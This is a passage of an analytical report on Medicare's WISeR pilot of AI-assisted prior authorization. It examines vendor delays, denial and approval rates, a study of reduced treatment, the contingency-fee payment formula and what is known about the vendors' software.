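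CMS's public statements are harder to defend than its letters. In a reply to members of Congress, it wrote that early data showed vendors reaching decisions in one to about three days. In a June letter published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), DelBene and more than two dozen colleagues objected that this figure seemed to count only the time until the vendor decided, leaving out the wait for a tracking number. Zyter's case shows another problem with this measure, because a vendor could decide every request within three days and still send no letters.

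DelBene's letter doesn't give the date of CMS's reply. If CMS replied before 6 February, it may not yet have known how bad the delays were. If it replied later, it told Congress that decisions took about three days at most after it had complained to Genzeon about cases that had waited 23 days.

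## What do the figures show about delays, denials and patients?

CMS told members of Congress that vendors were reaching decisions in one to about three days. The MACs sent CMS weekly status reports, and some of their numbers look much worse. EFF published one table from these reports, on two vendors' response times in January 2026, and wrote that "a significant number" of requests got no answer within 72 hours. The table is good evidence that the two vendors repeatedly broke the 72-hour rule in their first month, when all the vendors were still getting started. It doesn't cover the other four vendors or any later month.

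In another report, a MAC mentioned a request that had waited 83 days for an answer, almost 28 times the limit. The program began accepting requests on 5 January, so the wait reached 83 days on 29 March at the earliest. It is more likely that someone lost the request than that they spent twelve weeks reviewing it. We can't infer how long clinics usually waited from one extreme case, but it suggests the vendor had no reliable way to spot a forgotten request.

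In April, the University of Washington's medical system was waiting an average of 15 to 20 days for responses from Virtix, according to the *Snapshot Report* from Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Urgent requests, which vendors are supposed to answer within two days, took as long as ordinary ones. Nearly 100 of the system's patients were waiting for epidural injections. The report compares these waits with "pre-WISeR" approval times of one day for urgent requests and three for the rest. Traditional Medicare mostly didn't require approval for these treatments before January, so those times can't be its past waits. They are probably targets, since they match the response times that the report attributes to CMS.

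Virtix gave a very different account in June, when a spokesperson told Fu that the company makes its decisions within "a few days." The spokesperson said doctors could cause other delays by leaving out documents or being slow to appeal. Both sides could be describing the same cases, since Virtix counts the time for one decision, while a hospital may count all the time until it has an answer it can use, including the wait for a tracking number and any second attempt. But that can't fully explain the difference, because CMS had found that Virtix was missing the 72-hour limit even on its own part of the work.

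Some clinics also received late payments. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that Medicare should pay a claim with no problems within 15 days, but that he was seeing delays of six to eight weeks.

### More than 20,000 denials

Two vendors denied more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the program's first three months, according to EFF, which cites a status report of 30 March. One was Virtix, which denied more requests than it approved. The other was probably Zyter in Arizona, because the status reports come from the Medicare Administrative Contractors (MACs), and only Noridian, the MAC for Washington and Arizona, works with exactly two vendors.

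The number of denials is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the two vendors decided. The same number would be half of 40,000 requests but only a tenth of 200,000.

The denial count also probably includes some patients more than once. About 18,600 people in Washington used these services through traditional Medicare in all of 2024, according to Cantwell's office. If the second vendor was Zyter, more than 20,000 denials in three months seems too many for each to be a different person, unless demand in Arizona is far higher than in Washington. The MAC may have counted a new denial each time a clinic resubmitted a request, or counted several procedures for one patient separately.

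An approval rate is available only for Virtix. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot, reports that one contractor in Washington approved 47% of the requests it decided through 30 March. This matches EFF's description of Virtix, the state's only vendor.

Approval rates for other vendors are higher, but each measures something slightly different:

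| Place and vendor | Period | Approved | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, Virtix | To 30 March 2026 | 47% | Decisions issued |
| Texas, Cohere Health | Reported in March 2026 | 62%, rising to 84% | Requests, before and after a person reviewed them |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | May to August 2026 | About 80% | Probably cases that reached a decision |
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | Reported in June 2026 | 88% "immediate yes" | Cases where the clinical data supports approval |

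Ohio's 80% approval rate comes from Innovaccer's August slides for the Ohio State Medical Association. The company had logged 45,000 cases since May. It dismissed about 22% of them, for reasons such as a procedure that the pilot doesn't cover, and was waiting for medical records on another 15%. Those shares and the 80% add up to more than 100%, so the 80% can't refer to all 45,000 cases. If it refers to the cases that Innovaccer had decided, the company had approved about 22,700, or roughly half of all the cases it received.

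Humata's 88% is the share of requests its software approves immediately when the clinical data supports approval, according to its chief executive, Jeremy Friese. It isn't the share of all requests approved, so Humata could deny most requests and still report 88%. By this measure, about one in eight requests supported by the clinical data isn't approved immediately.

### Why a denial is not necessarily a mistake

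A vendor has to deny a request if the file doesn't prove that the patient meets the coverage policy, even if the patient does. For example, a doctor might know that an earlier injection relieved the pain for six months but not have recorded a pain score. The denial would be correct under the rules but delay treatment the patient needs. Such cases were probably common early on, when clinics were learning what to send. Until April, one failed item also meant the whole request was denied.

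A 47% approval rate doesn't mean that 53% of patients went without care, because a denied request can be approved when the clinic resubmits it. Suppose that 100 patients each need one procedure, and a vendor approves 40 of the requests and denies 60. The clinics resubmit all 60 with better paperwork, and the vendor approves 35. It has now approved 75 of 160 submissions, or 47%, but 75 of the 100 patients can have their treatment. These numbers are invented, and Virtix's real ones may be better or worse.

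CMS also chose these services because it thought providers overused them. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, a scholarly article, calls the choice defensible and notes that the services are not usually the first treatment for a condition. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, had flagged one of them, kyphoplasty (a form of vertebral augmentation), as overused. If many requests are for poor care, a vendor that does its job well will deny many of them.

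That argument has limits in Washington. Abe Sutton of CMS told KFF Health News that "the percentage of providers committing waste, fraud, and abuse is small." A few providers could still account for a large share of requests, and honest doctors sometimes order treatment that won't help. But it is hard to believe that most of the requests Virtix decided were for unjustified care. Missing paperwork, an unusually strict reading of the rules and errors are more likely explanations for a large part of the denials.

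Comparisons with other states also suggest that Virtix's denial rate was too high. If 84% is the right figure for Texas, Virtix denied requests at more than three times the Texas rate. The two states have different local coverage policies, and Virtix didn't review skin substitutes, so the rates could differ, but differences in the care doctors requested probably can't explain such a large gap. CMS had also questioned Virtix's denials in its March letter. Together, this evidence gives good reason to suspect that Virtix denied many requests it should have approved, but we can't determine how many from it.

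CMS could measure wrongful denials by giving a random sample of denied files to independent clinicians, who would apply the same policy without knowing the vendor's answer. A second sample of approved files would catch wrongful approvals. Approval rates don't measure either kind of error. During Innovaccer's planned period of automatic approvals, its rate would have been 100%, regardless of how many requests were for useless care.

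For now, outsiders mostly have individual examples. Webb told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but that the reviewer denied the spinal procedure because of numbness. If his account is right, that denial was a factual error rather than a medical disagreement. A few such accounts can prove that errors happen, but they are too few to estimate how often.

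### Is it fair to compare WISeR with Medicare Advantage?

In its lawsuit, EFF compared Texas with Medicare Advantage. Citing a Washington Post article, it said that only 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first, rising to 84% after human review, according to Healthcare Dive. Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly approved 92% of requests nationwide.

The 62% is the wrong number to use. Under CMS's rules, software can approve a request but only a clinician can deny one, so the 62% may be the share that Cohere's software approved by itself, with the other 38% sent to a person for review. If so, the vendor approved 84% of requests in its first official decisions and denied 16%. If the 84% instead includes requests that clinics had to resubmit, the approval rate on first decisions was lower, and more patients faced a delay.

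Even comparing 84% with 92% is not a fair test of how strict the reviewers are. Medicare Advantage insurers require approval for a much wider range of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS suspects are overused. Doctors have also had years to learn what those insurers want. And the 92% includes partial approvals, which WISeR's vendors couldn't give when the Washington Post published its Texas figures in March. A request that a Medicare Advantage insurer would have partly approved could therefore count as a denial in Texas.

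A better comparison would cover the same procedures in the same state and count full approvals, partial approvals and resubmissions the same way. The difference between Texas and Medicare Advantage is too small to support much of a conclusion. Washington's 47% is so much lower that differences in procedures, location and counting probably don't explain the whole gap.

Critics also use appeals in Medicare Advantage to argue that many denials are wrong. In 2024, patients and providers appealed 11.5% of denied requests, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, according to KFF figures in Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. A letter from Rep. DelBene's office cites a similar figure of 75% from a 2018 inspector general's report.

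Those percentages apply only to denials that someone appealed. Multiplying KFF's two figures shows that about 9% of all denials were reversed. The true error rate could easily be higher, because many patients with a good case never appeal. But the figures don't show that four in five denials are mistakes, since people are more likely to appeal when they expect to win, and some win only because they add missing documents.

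WISeR has no equivalent figure because providers can't appeal a denied request directly. The closest substitute would be the share of denials that vendors reverse after a resubmission or a call between doctors. House Democrats asked CMS in June how many decisions changed after such calls, according to Healthcare Dive.

### How long patients waited, and what it did to them

The Washington State Hospital Association did the widest survey of patients' waits, collecting answers from 16 hospitals. Cantwell's office published the results in April. The hospitals reported that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures they used to get in about two.

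The report isn't entirely clear about what the hospitals were timing. In the text, Cantwell's office describes four to eight weeks as the time to get approval, and Hanson repeats that description, but a table gives the same numbers as the time to complete the procedure. The table is more likely to be right, because most of these treatments didn't need Medicare's approval before 2026 and so couldn't have had a two-week approval time. The hospitals probably found that patients waited two to six weeks longer for treatment.

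The association represents hospitals that earn money from these procedures and have to do the extra paperwork. The survey's round numbers look more like estimates than averages from patient records. It also covers only one state, whose vendor CMS had singled out for delays. The survey is good evidence of a problem in Washington but shouldn't be generalized to the other five states.

The hospitals also complained that many denials were inconsistent with the clinical criteria and gave no clear reason. They said they had added staff and working hours to deal with requests. Some rescheduled patients several times. According to the association, hospitals were increasingly treating patients in the order that approvals arrived rather than in order of medical need.

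EFF's records also include complaints from Ohio, in responses to the March 2026 feedback form about Innovaccer. EFF doesn't say how many people responded or how CMS and its contractors invited them. Several of the free-text comments link long waits directly to patients' suffering. One practice described patients "calling our offices crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed." Another respondent wrote about three patients who cried at the bedside while waiting for vertebral augmentation. Medicare's advisers had flagged that treatment as overused, but it can still be right for some patients with a broken bone in their spine.

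Complaint forms can show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often. These comments describe specific events that CMS could check against Innovaccer's logs and the patients' records. They are consistent with what Innovaccer later said about the large number of calls from clinics asking for updates. They also show that Medicare had received reports of harm by March.

Richard Badalamente's case shows how a delay can affect a patient. Fu reports that Badalamente, an 88-year-old in Washington state, had been getting epidural injections for back pain since 2014, and each usually worked for about two years. His last had been in 2023. When the pain came back, his doctor sent Virtix a request in early February 2026. Virtix denied it, and Badalamente spent two months asking his doctor for news. He went from one cane to two, then to a walker, and struggled to care for his wife. Virtix eventually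 approved the request, and he had the injection in late April.

Badalamente seems an unlikely target for a program against waste, because he described relief lasting far longer than the three months that CMS requires before a repeat injection. Virtix may have followed the rules in denying the first request if his doctor left something out. But Virtix eventually approved the injection, so Medicare saved nothing on the procedure by denying it at first, and Badalamente spent nearly three months in worsening pain while he waited.

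Hanson is right that CMS's letters to the vendors don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. The patients' accounts and the hospital survey are stronger evidence of harm, because pain and lost mobility during a delay are harms even if the treatment eventually comes. There is much less evidence of lasting injury. Andrew Jones, who runs Confluence Health in central Washington, told Cantwell's office that he feared some patients would turn to addictive painkillers. The worry is reasonable, since injections are one alternative to opioids, but he was describing a risk he hadn't measured.

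### The first study of what happened to treatment

On 26 October 2026, the medical journal JAMA published a research letter by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University. They examined whether patients in the six states received less of the targeted care after WISeR began. They didn't study approvals or denials.

The researchers used Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records. It contains more than 310 million patient records from about 2,200 hospitals and 49,300 clinics, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). For every state and month, the researchers counted the visits at which traditional Medicare patients received a billed service that needs authorization under WISeR. Their list had 41 services, presumably because they counted separately some procedures that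 CMS groups into its 13 categories.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to separate WISeR's effect from any nationwide decline in use. They measured the change in use in the six pilot states between 2024–2025 and the first half of 2026, then subtracted the change in the other 44 states and the District of Columbia. If visits had dropped by 150 a month in a pilot state and 50 a month elsewhere, the estimated effect of WISeR would be a drop of 100 a month.

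| Service | Change in monthly visits | January–June | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −109.6 | −15.0% | About −21% | About −9% |
| Other targeted services | −56.3 | −19.5% | About −21% | About −18% |

The quarterly figures come from the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. The fall of about 20% applies only to services other than epidurals, although TechTarget applied it to all the targeted services. Calculating back from the researchers' numbers gives a normal monthly level of about 730 visits for epidurals and 290 for the other services, so the combined fall was about 16%.

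The researchers also checked services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but then left out. Use of those services didn't change significantly, which makes some other explanations for the fall in treatment less likely. For example, the researchers counted visits, so if many patients had left traditional Medicare in the six states, visits for the omitted services would have fallen too. The check would be weaker if those services are rare, because a real change in a small number is hard to detect.

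Medicare's new flat rate for skin substitutes may also complicate the results, because it began on the same day as WISeR. It applied nationwide, so the comparison with other states should remove most of its effect. But if the pilot states had relied more heavily on expensive skin substitutes, the price cut would have affected them more, and the study's estimate of WISeR's effect would include part of the price cut's effect. The new rate can't explain the fall in epidurals.

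The study is the best evidence so far that WISeR reduced treatment, but it doesn't show how. Vendors denied some requests, but some doctors may also have stopped offering a procedure because of the paperwork, and some patients may have given up or still been waiting. If a clinic gave an injection and Medicare later refused to pay, the visit could still appear in the data as care delivered.

The study also can't distinguish wasteful care from care that patients needed, which Neprash calls "the key question we can't yet answer." A count of visits shows that fewer people had injections, but not whether those who went without would have benefited. To find out, researchers would have to identify likely candidates for treatment and track outcomes such as pain, painkiller use and later surgery or hospital care. They could also check whether the drop was largest among patients who clearly failed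 Medicare's criteria. If it was just as large among patients who met them, the program would be blocking needed care as well as wasteful care.

The recovery in epidurals suggests that confusion and delay caused a good part of the first quarter's drop. Medicare's basic rules for these injections existed before the pilot. If most of the missing injections in early 2026 had plainly broken those rules, the vendors should have kept denying them and the gap should have stayed wide. Instead, it shrank by more than half within three months. The University of Minnesota suggests that clinics and vendors sorted out early problems, that doctors learned to meet the requirements, or both. Some of the early drop may also have been injections that patients received a month or two late.

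Doctors may simply have learned to describe unnecessary injections in the right words, as a supporter of WISeR could argue, but that would hardly be a success for the program either. Barnett, who is also a physician, raised a similar concern in Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), asking whether the extra work is justified by "what might be relatively little change in who gets care."

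The other services are more encouraging for CMS, because they barely recovered from their decline. They include expensive implants and skin substitutes, where preventing one unnecessary procedure can save far more than preventing one injection. But a lasting decline doesn't prove waste, because patients who need a treatment, such as a bladder stimulator, can also give up on it permanently.

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, funded the study. One author disclosed ties to Arnold Ventures, and the other disclosed ties to Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, a health insurer. The study's conclusions are cautious and don't obviously favor either side.

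### Do the early figures still hold?

Most of the worst numbers come from January to April, and there are signs of improvement since then. The gap in epidural injections narrowed in the second quarter. Innovaccer was approving about 80% of cases in Ohio by August and said it had refined its clinical criteria after hearing from providers. There is no earlier Ohio rate to compare this with, and one would be almost meaningless because the company planned to approve everything at first.

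The picture is least clear in Washington. Doctors there were still complaining in June, but the 47% approval rate is now more than eight months old. Since then, CMS has allowed partial approvals and changed the requirements for epidurals, and clinics have had time to improve their paperwork. Virtix's approval rate could be much higher today even if its reviewers still judge cases the same way.

CMS could settle much of this by publishing the same few numbers for all six vendors every month. In June, 31 House Democrats asked it to provide response times, denial rates and the reasons for denials by 15 July, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. They also asked for the average time from a clinic's first request to the final payment, which would be especially useful because it would include the waits for tracking numbers, resubmissions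 and payments that the 72-hour rule leaves out. CMS does not appear to have published a full set of these figures.

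## Does the way vendors are paid reward denials?

WISeR's vendors earn money only when Medicare doesn't pay for something they reviewed, and they cover the cost of every review themselves.

CMS made the basic design public in June 2025, before it chose the vendors. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), each company would receive a percentage of the savings from "requests that did not result in a paid claim." The payment section doesn't give the percentage, and outside reports differ. EFF wrote in March 2026 that vendors could get as much as 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered later put the share at up to 25%, and Gardner and Schuman, in a video for the news outlet More Perfect Union, put it at 25%.

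The official rate is 25% for every service and locality, according to the May 2026 version of CMS's participant guide, which has no separate rates for particular vendors or years. The signed participation agreements override the guide if the two conflict, and a second three-year agreement period begins in 2029, so the rate could change. "Up to 25%" is also accurate, because CMS makes two adjustments that can only lower the payment.

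### What counts as money saved

When a vendor denies a prior authorization request, there is no bill, so CMS has to estimate the averted expenditure, meaning the money that Medicare is counted as having saved. It uses this formula:

Payment = average cost to Medicare × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The average cost is based on claims that Medicare paid for the same service in the same state over the previous 12 months, updated to current prices. It leaves out the patient's share of the bill but generally includes other services billed on the same claim for the same day, so a vendor can earn more from a denial than it would if the average covered only the procedure.

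The discount is meant to keep CMS from paying vendors for denials that would have happened anyway, since the MACs already denied some claims for these services as medically unnecessary before WISeR. If the MACs in a state denied 3% of claims for a service on those grounds in 2025, CMS cuts the vendor's payment for that service by 3%. For most services the discount is probably small, because the MACs check few claims closely. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's watchdog agency, cites an earlier finding that people manually review less than 1% of Medicare claims.

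For pre-payment review, CMS has an actual bill and uses that instead of an average. The rest of the calculation is the same.

A vendor therefore earns much more per denial for some services than for others, even though the percentage is the same. At the 2024 average of $21,200 for a skin-substitute service, a vendor would have earned up to $5,300 per denial. Medicare's new flat rate should have cut that payment sharply, because CMS calculates the average at current prices.

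An averted expenditure can also overstate what Medicare saves. If a vendor denies an injection and the patient has surgery instead, Medicare pays for the surgery, but the formula still credits the vendor with the full average cost of the injection. CMS planned to watch for increases in surgery, painkiller prescriptions and hospital visits, which could reveal the problem across a whole state. But CMS doesn't subtract the cost of other care from the savings it credits to each denial.

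### When a denial doesn't stand

A vendor loses its payment for a denial if the provider resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it. It also loses the payment if the provider goes ahead with the treatment and wins an appeal, and CMS takes back any money it has already paid. If the vendor denies the same request three times within the 120 days, it gets only one payment.

After 120 days, CMS treats another request from the same clinic as new. The vendor keeps its payment for the first denial even if it approves the new request, and can be paid again if it denies that one too. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short document defending the payment rules, therefore overstates the limit when it promises only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times a clinic resubmits. The guide also defines a resubmission as coming from the same provider. Read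 literally, that definition would let a vendor keep its payment for a denial even if the patient went to another clinic and got approved there.

The 120 days run from the vendor's decision, so a clinic that hears about a denial late has less time to respond. CMS told Zyter in late February that the company had sent no decision letters in Arizona. If a clinic first learned of a January denial seven weeks later, it had about ten weeks left to correct its paperwork and resubmit before a resubmission could no longer affect the vendor's payment. There is no evidence that Zyter delayed its letters to protect its payment, but CMS could remove the problem by counting the 120 days from when the clinic receives the decision.

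CMS settles payments every quarter, after waiting at least 120 days for resubmissions. The final accounts for January to March 2026 therefore couldn't be ready before late July. CMS may advance a vendor half of its projected payment for a quarter, without any quality adjustment, and deduct the advance from the final total. CMS originally planned to hold payments for up to a year if a clinic had resubmitted the request, but the current guide mentions only the 120-day hold.

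### An example with a $1,000 service

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Medicare's average cost for the service is $1,000, and the discount is zero.

| What happens | Vendor's income |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves the request | $0 |
| The vendor denies it and the denial stands | $250 |
| The denial stands, but a low quality score cuts pay by 5% | $237.50 |
| The denial stands, but a very low quality score cuts pay by 10% | $225 |
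| The clinic resubmits within 120 days and the vendor approves | $0 |
| The provider treats the patient and wins an appeal | $0, after repaying any money already received |

These amounts don't include the vendor's costs. An approval by software is probably cheap, while a denial needs a clinician's time and may lead to resubmissions and phone calls. If a denial costs the vendor $50 more than an approval on average, one denial in five has to stand for the vendor to break even. For a $5,000 service with the same costs, only one in 25 has to stand. The vendor therefore has more financial reason to deny expensive treatments than cheap ones.

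Now suppose that the vendor wrongly denies 100 requests for the $1,000 service. Its income depends on how many of those patients get the decision reversed:

| Denials reversed | Income at full quality | Income after a 10% quality cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $25,000 | $22,500 |
| 10 | $22,500 | $20,250 |
| 50 | $12,500 | $11,250 |
| 90 | $2,500 | $2,250 |
| 100 | $0 | $0 |

At the 9% reversal rate for Medicare Advantage denials, the vendor in this example would keep $22,750 at full quality. WISeR's actual reversal rate is probably higher, because resubmitting a request is much easier than appealing. But a short-staffed clinic may not resubmit, and a patient who can't risk paying for the treatment may never get as far as an appeal. A vendor would therefore earn the most by wrongly denying treatment to the people least able to resubmit or appeal.

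Losing the payment is also a weak punishment, because the formula adds no fine for a wrongful denial. Apart from its own costs, a vendor that denies a valid request and later has to approve it is no worse off than if it had approved the request at once. To deter wrongful denials, CMS has to rely on its quality scores and its powers to discipline vendors.

### How much a bad quality score costs

CMS wrote in 2025 that the quality adjustment would be critical to "minimizing any adverse incentives" in the program. It planned to audit whether vendors' decisions followed Medicare's coverage rules, and to measure processing times, the results of resubmissions and how often providers won appeals. It also planned to survey providers and patients and count some of their answers in the score. In its later description of the payment method, CMS says the adjustment reflects accuracy and timeliness and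 may add other measures.

Each vendor gets a total score every quarter, expressed as a percentage of the available points. CMS then adjusts the vendor's pay:

| Quality score | Share of payment the vendor receives |
|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% |
| 60–84% | 95% |
| Below 60% | 90% |

EFF found the same 5% and 10% cuts in the Data Reporting Guide and argued that they are too small to protect patients. The numbers support that criticism, since a vendor can miss 15% of the available points without losing any money. Below 60%, a vendor loses the same amount whether it scores 59% or zero, so the formula doesn't reward any improvement that leaves it below that line.

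The cut applies to all of a vendor's payments for the quarter, which makes it more serious than a fine on individual mistakes, but a vendor could still make up for it with more denials. Suppose a vendor correctly denies 1,000 requests for the $1,000 service and earns $250,000. If it wrongly denied another 112 requests and none of those denials were reversed, it would earn slightly more than $250,000 even after the maximum 10% cut. With a 5% cut, 53 extra denials would be enough. These figures leave out the cost of the extra reviews and any further action by CMS.

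Combining accuracy and speed in one score can also reward a vendor for denying a request when the file is incomplete. The rules let the vendor meet its three-day deadline by denying the request for lack of evidence. If the clinic never sends the missing record, the vendor gets paid, even if the patient qualified for the treatment. A phone call to the clinic might have solved the problem, but the vendor earns nothing under the formula for making one.

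CMS has stronger penalties outside the formula. It can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments altogether or expel a vendor from the program. In its published answers, it also threatened payment penalties for vendors without working portals. Expulsion is a far bigger threat than a 10% cut because it would cost a vendor years of income. But CMS can use these powers against wrongful denials only if it detects them in its audits and is willing to act. It demanded corrective action plans from Innovaccer over its portal and from Virtix over missed deadlines, so neither case shows what it would do about a vendor that wrongly denied care.

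### The warning from Medicare's actuary

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that CMS's actuary warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible" and that patients could be affected. The newsletter doesn't give a page number for the quotation, but it probably comes from the Office of the Actuary's estimates of the program's impact, which EFF lists at pages 39 to 46 of its main September file, "Combined Records." EFF's September article makes the same argument about incentives but doesn't mention the actuary.

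If the quotation is accurate, it is more damaging to CMS than the same words from EFF or a doctors' group would be, because the Office of the Actuary has no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk. It would also mean that someone inside the agency raised the problem before the vendors reviewed their first case.

Still, the actuary may have gone on to say that audits and appeals would control the problem, or may have been describing an earlier version of the payment method, which CMS changed in December 2025. Neither HEALTH CARE un-covered's article nor EFF's index gives the actuary's estimates of how much WISeR would save. Those estimates would help show whether the actuary expected vendors to act on the incentive or was only pointing out a risk. An assumed high rate of denials, for example, would suggest that the actuary expected them to act on it.

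### How CMS answers the criticism

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS believes vendors "will not be incentivized to deny prior authorization requests" by the payment method.

That misdescribes the formula, which pays vendors nothing for an approval and 25% of the estimated saving for a denial that stands. CMS has a stronger argument when it says that other rules discourage "inappropriate" denials. It cites the clinician's review, the audits and the payment that vendors lose after a reversal. Vendors also have to pay for every resubmission, and The National Law Review notes that there is no limit on resubmissions, so a careless denial can become expensive.

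That last point gives vendors a real reason not to deny cheap services or requests from clinics that keep trying. It does little when a clinic gives up after the first denial, because the vendor then has no more costs and keeps the payment.

CMS also stresses that WISeR doesn't change Medicare's coverage rules. Vendors can't invent a stricter test for an epidural injection, and an auditor can check each decision against the written policy. This limits how far a vendor could go to increase its profit. But the policies require judgment on some questions, such as whether a patient's records prove that gentler treatment failed. Financial pressure is most likely to affect decisions in these borderline cases, where an auditor may also find it hard to show that a decision was wrong.

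CMS justifies the pilot partly by doctors' "inherent incentive to bill higher volumes of services." If payment can influence honest doctors enough to justify new checks, it can influence vendors too.

### How Medicare pays its other reviewers

GAO explains that CMS pays the MACs for their own pre-payment reviews according to what the reviews cost. A MAC doesn't get a share of the money when it denies a claim, so it has no direct financial reason to prefer denial or approval. But it also has little to gain from finding more waste or working more cheaply. CMS chose to test paying vendors a share of the savings partly as an alternative to the usual way of paying contractors.

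Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractors are a closer match. They look for improper payments after Medicare has paid the bill and receive a contingency fee, a percentage of the money recovered. *Is WISeR Wise?*, from the consulting firm PYA, compares the vendors to these auditors, whom critics call "bounty hunters." *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, makes the same comparison and says that providers have long criticized the auditors for aggressive denials. Providers lose money to these audits, so their complaints don't prove that the auditors were usually wrong, but they do show that CMS had good reason to expect a fight over incentives.

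WISeR differs from recovery auditing mainly in when the review happens. Recovery auditors review claims after the patient has been treated, so a mistake mainly costs the provider money. If a WISeR vendor wrongly denies a prior authorization request, the patient may go without care. Contingency fees are therefore riskier in WISeR and need stronger safeguards than in recovery auditing.

### Does the incentive change what vendors decide?

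EFF is right that its records confirm a financial incentive for vendors to deny care, although CMS's own payment documents also show this. EFF says that vendors lose their payment when a denial is reversed on appeal, but omits that they also lose it after a successful resubmission. The omission is important because resubmitting is the usual way to challenge a denial.

It is much harder to show that the incentive has affected any decision. All six vendors work under the same formula, yet Virtix approved only 47% of the requests it decided through March, while Innovaccer was approving about 80% of cases by August. Something besides the formula must explain that gap. Virtix also made it easier for clinics to earn an exemption from review than CMS required. Vendors earn nothing from exempt clinics, so Virtix gave up some possible income, though it also saved the cost of those reviews.

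Badalamente's case in Washington is another reason for caution. Virtix denied his injection, then approved it within about three months, so under the formula the company should have earned nothing from the denial. This doesn't rule out a financial motive, because a vendor can't know in advance which patients will keep trying. But poor paperwork or a careless review would explain the denial just as well.

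Better evidence would be a denial target in a vendor's internal emails, or bonuses for staff who deny more requests. EFF's September article and its index of the records don't mention either. If a vendor denied expensive treatments more often than cheap ones for patients with equally strong cases, money would be a plausible reason. CMS's quarterly payment reports would show how much each vendor earned and how it scored on quality, but EFF doesn't list any among the records it has received.

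The pilot won't settle this question. CMS says it is testing the new way of paying vendors, among other things, but it gave all six vendors the same terms. If it had paid three of them a fixed fee per review, it could have compared how often each group wrongly denied care.

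## What do the records reveal about the AI and the people who check it?

EFF's records contain far more about portals, letters and contracts than about the software that sorts requests or the clinicians who decide the ones it doesn't approve. A vendor's financial interest in denials can affect a patient only through that software and those clinicians.

### What the software can do

Vendors must accept requests by fax, mail, web portal and Medicare's system for exchanging documents, according to CMS's participant guide. Part of their work is therefore turning scanned pages into searchable text. Their first checks, such as whether the Medicare number is valid, are simple look-ups that don't need AI.

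AI is more useful for the medical question. To review a request for a repeat epidural injection, the software would have to find the pain scores from before and after the last one, work out whether the patient got enough relief for long enough, and count the patient's sessions over the past year. It would then compare those facts with the coverage policy. If everything matches, it can approve the request. Otherwise it can pass the file to a clinician, perhaps with a summary or recommendation.

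*Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026), a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, argues that automating clearly approvable requests could meaningfully reduce paperwork and delays. The brief also notes that insurers' tools often go further, determining whether a patient meets the requirements and generating recommendations and letters.

Each step can go wrong. Text recognition can turn an 8 into a 3 on a poor fax. The software can attach a pain score to the wrong visit or miss the "no" in "no numbness." Even if it extracts every fact correctly, it can apply the policy too strictly, for instance by treating a doctor's general description of failed physical therapy as no evidence.

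### What the vendors say about their systems

In its 2025 call for applications, CMS sought companies that had already managed prior authorization for other insurers, including Medicare Advantage plans, and could show that their technology would work with traditional Medicare's payment processes. CMS staff used a 12-page guidebook to assess the candidates. Experience with other insurers shows that a company can handle many requests, but not how often its software is right.

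The vendors' public descriptions are short and promotional. Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, says on its website that "technology-enhanced review" indicates whether a request is complete. The documents are then checked against Medicare's criteria, and "human clinical validation occurs when needed." Genzeon doesn't specify whether software or a person checks the documents. "When needed" is compatible with CMS's rule only if it includes every denial.

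Cohere Health, in Texas, makes the clearest promise, saying in a statement quoted by HEALTH CARE un-covered that its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals." Humata Health, in Oklahoma, also emphasizes fast approvals. Its launch announcement, carried by HIT Consultant (2025), describes its technology as proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect it without Humata's permission.

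Zyter, in Arizona, sells similar products to private health plans. ZyterTruCare (2025) advertised in a press release a version of its platform that uses AI and text recognition to take in prior authorization requests and route them automatically. Another Zyter product, Symphony, automates prior authorization review and appeals and keeps an auditable record of decisions, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Zyter may run something different for WISeR, but if its Medicare system keeps the same kind of record, the company could show CMS what the software recommended in each case and what the clinician then decided.

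There is less information about the other two companies. Innovaccer's software was still incomplete in April. Virtix's main business is risk-adjustment coding for Medicare Advantage insurers, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. That work involves recording patients' diagnoses, which affect how much Medicare pays the insurer. Finding a diagnosis in a chart requires some of the same technology as WISeR, but skill at that doesn't guarantee skill at deciding whether a treatment meets a coverage policy.

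### Palantir's part in the Arizona system

The passages in the applications that drew the most attention are about Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its military and immigration enforcement work. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, the advocacy group that wants to end WISeR, describes Palantir as one of four companies in the consortium behind Zyter's operation in Arizona. EFF noted that Zyter uses Palantir's software infrastructure, according to Common Dreams' *Trove of Documents Exposes Secret Palantir Role in Medicare's AI Pilot Program*.

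In its application, Zyter told CMS that Palantir "provides mission critical software infrastructure for CMS" and for other agencies and several insurers. Zyter was trying to win a contract, and naming a supplier CMS already used was an obvious way to reassure the agency. Another released document describes Palantir as providing "AI-driven decision-making solutions" to federal bodies and to insurers such as Humana and Cigna.

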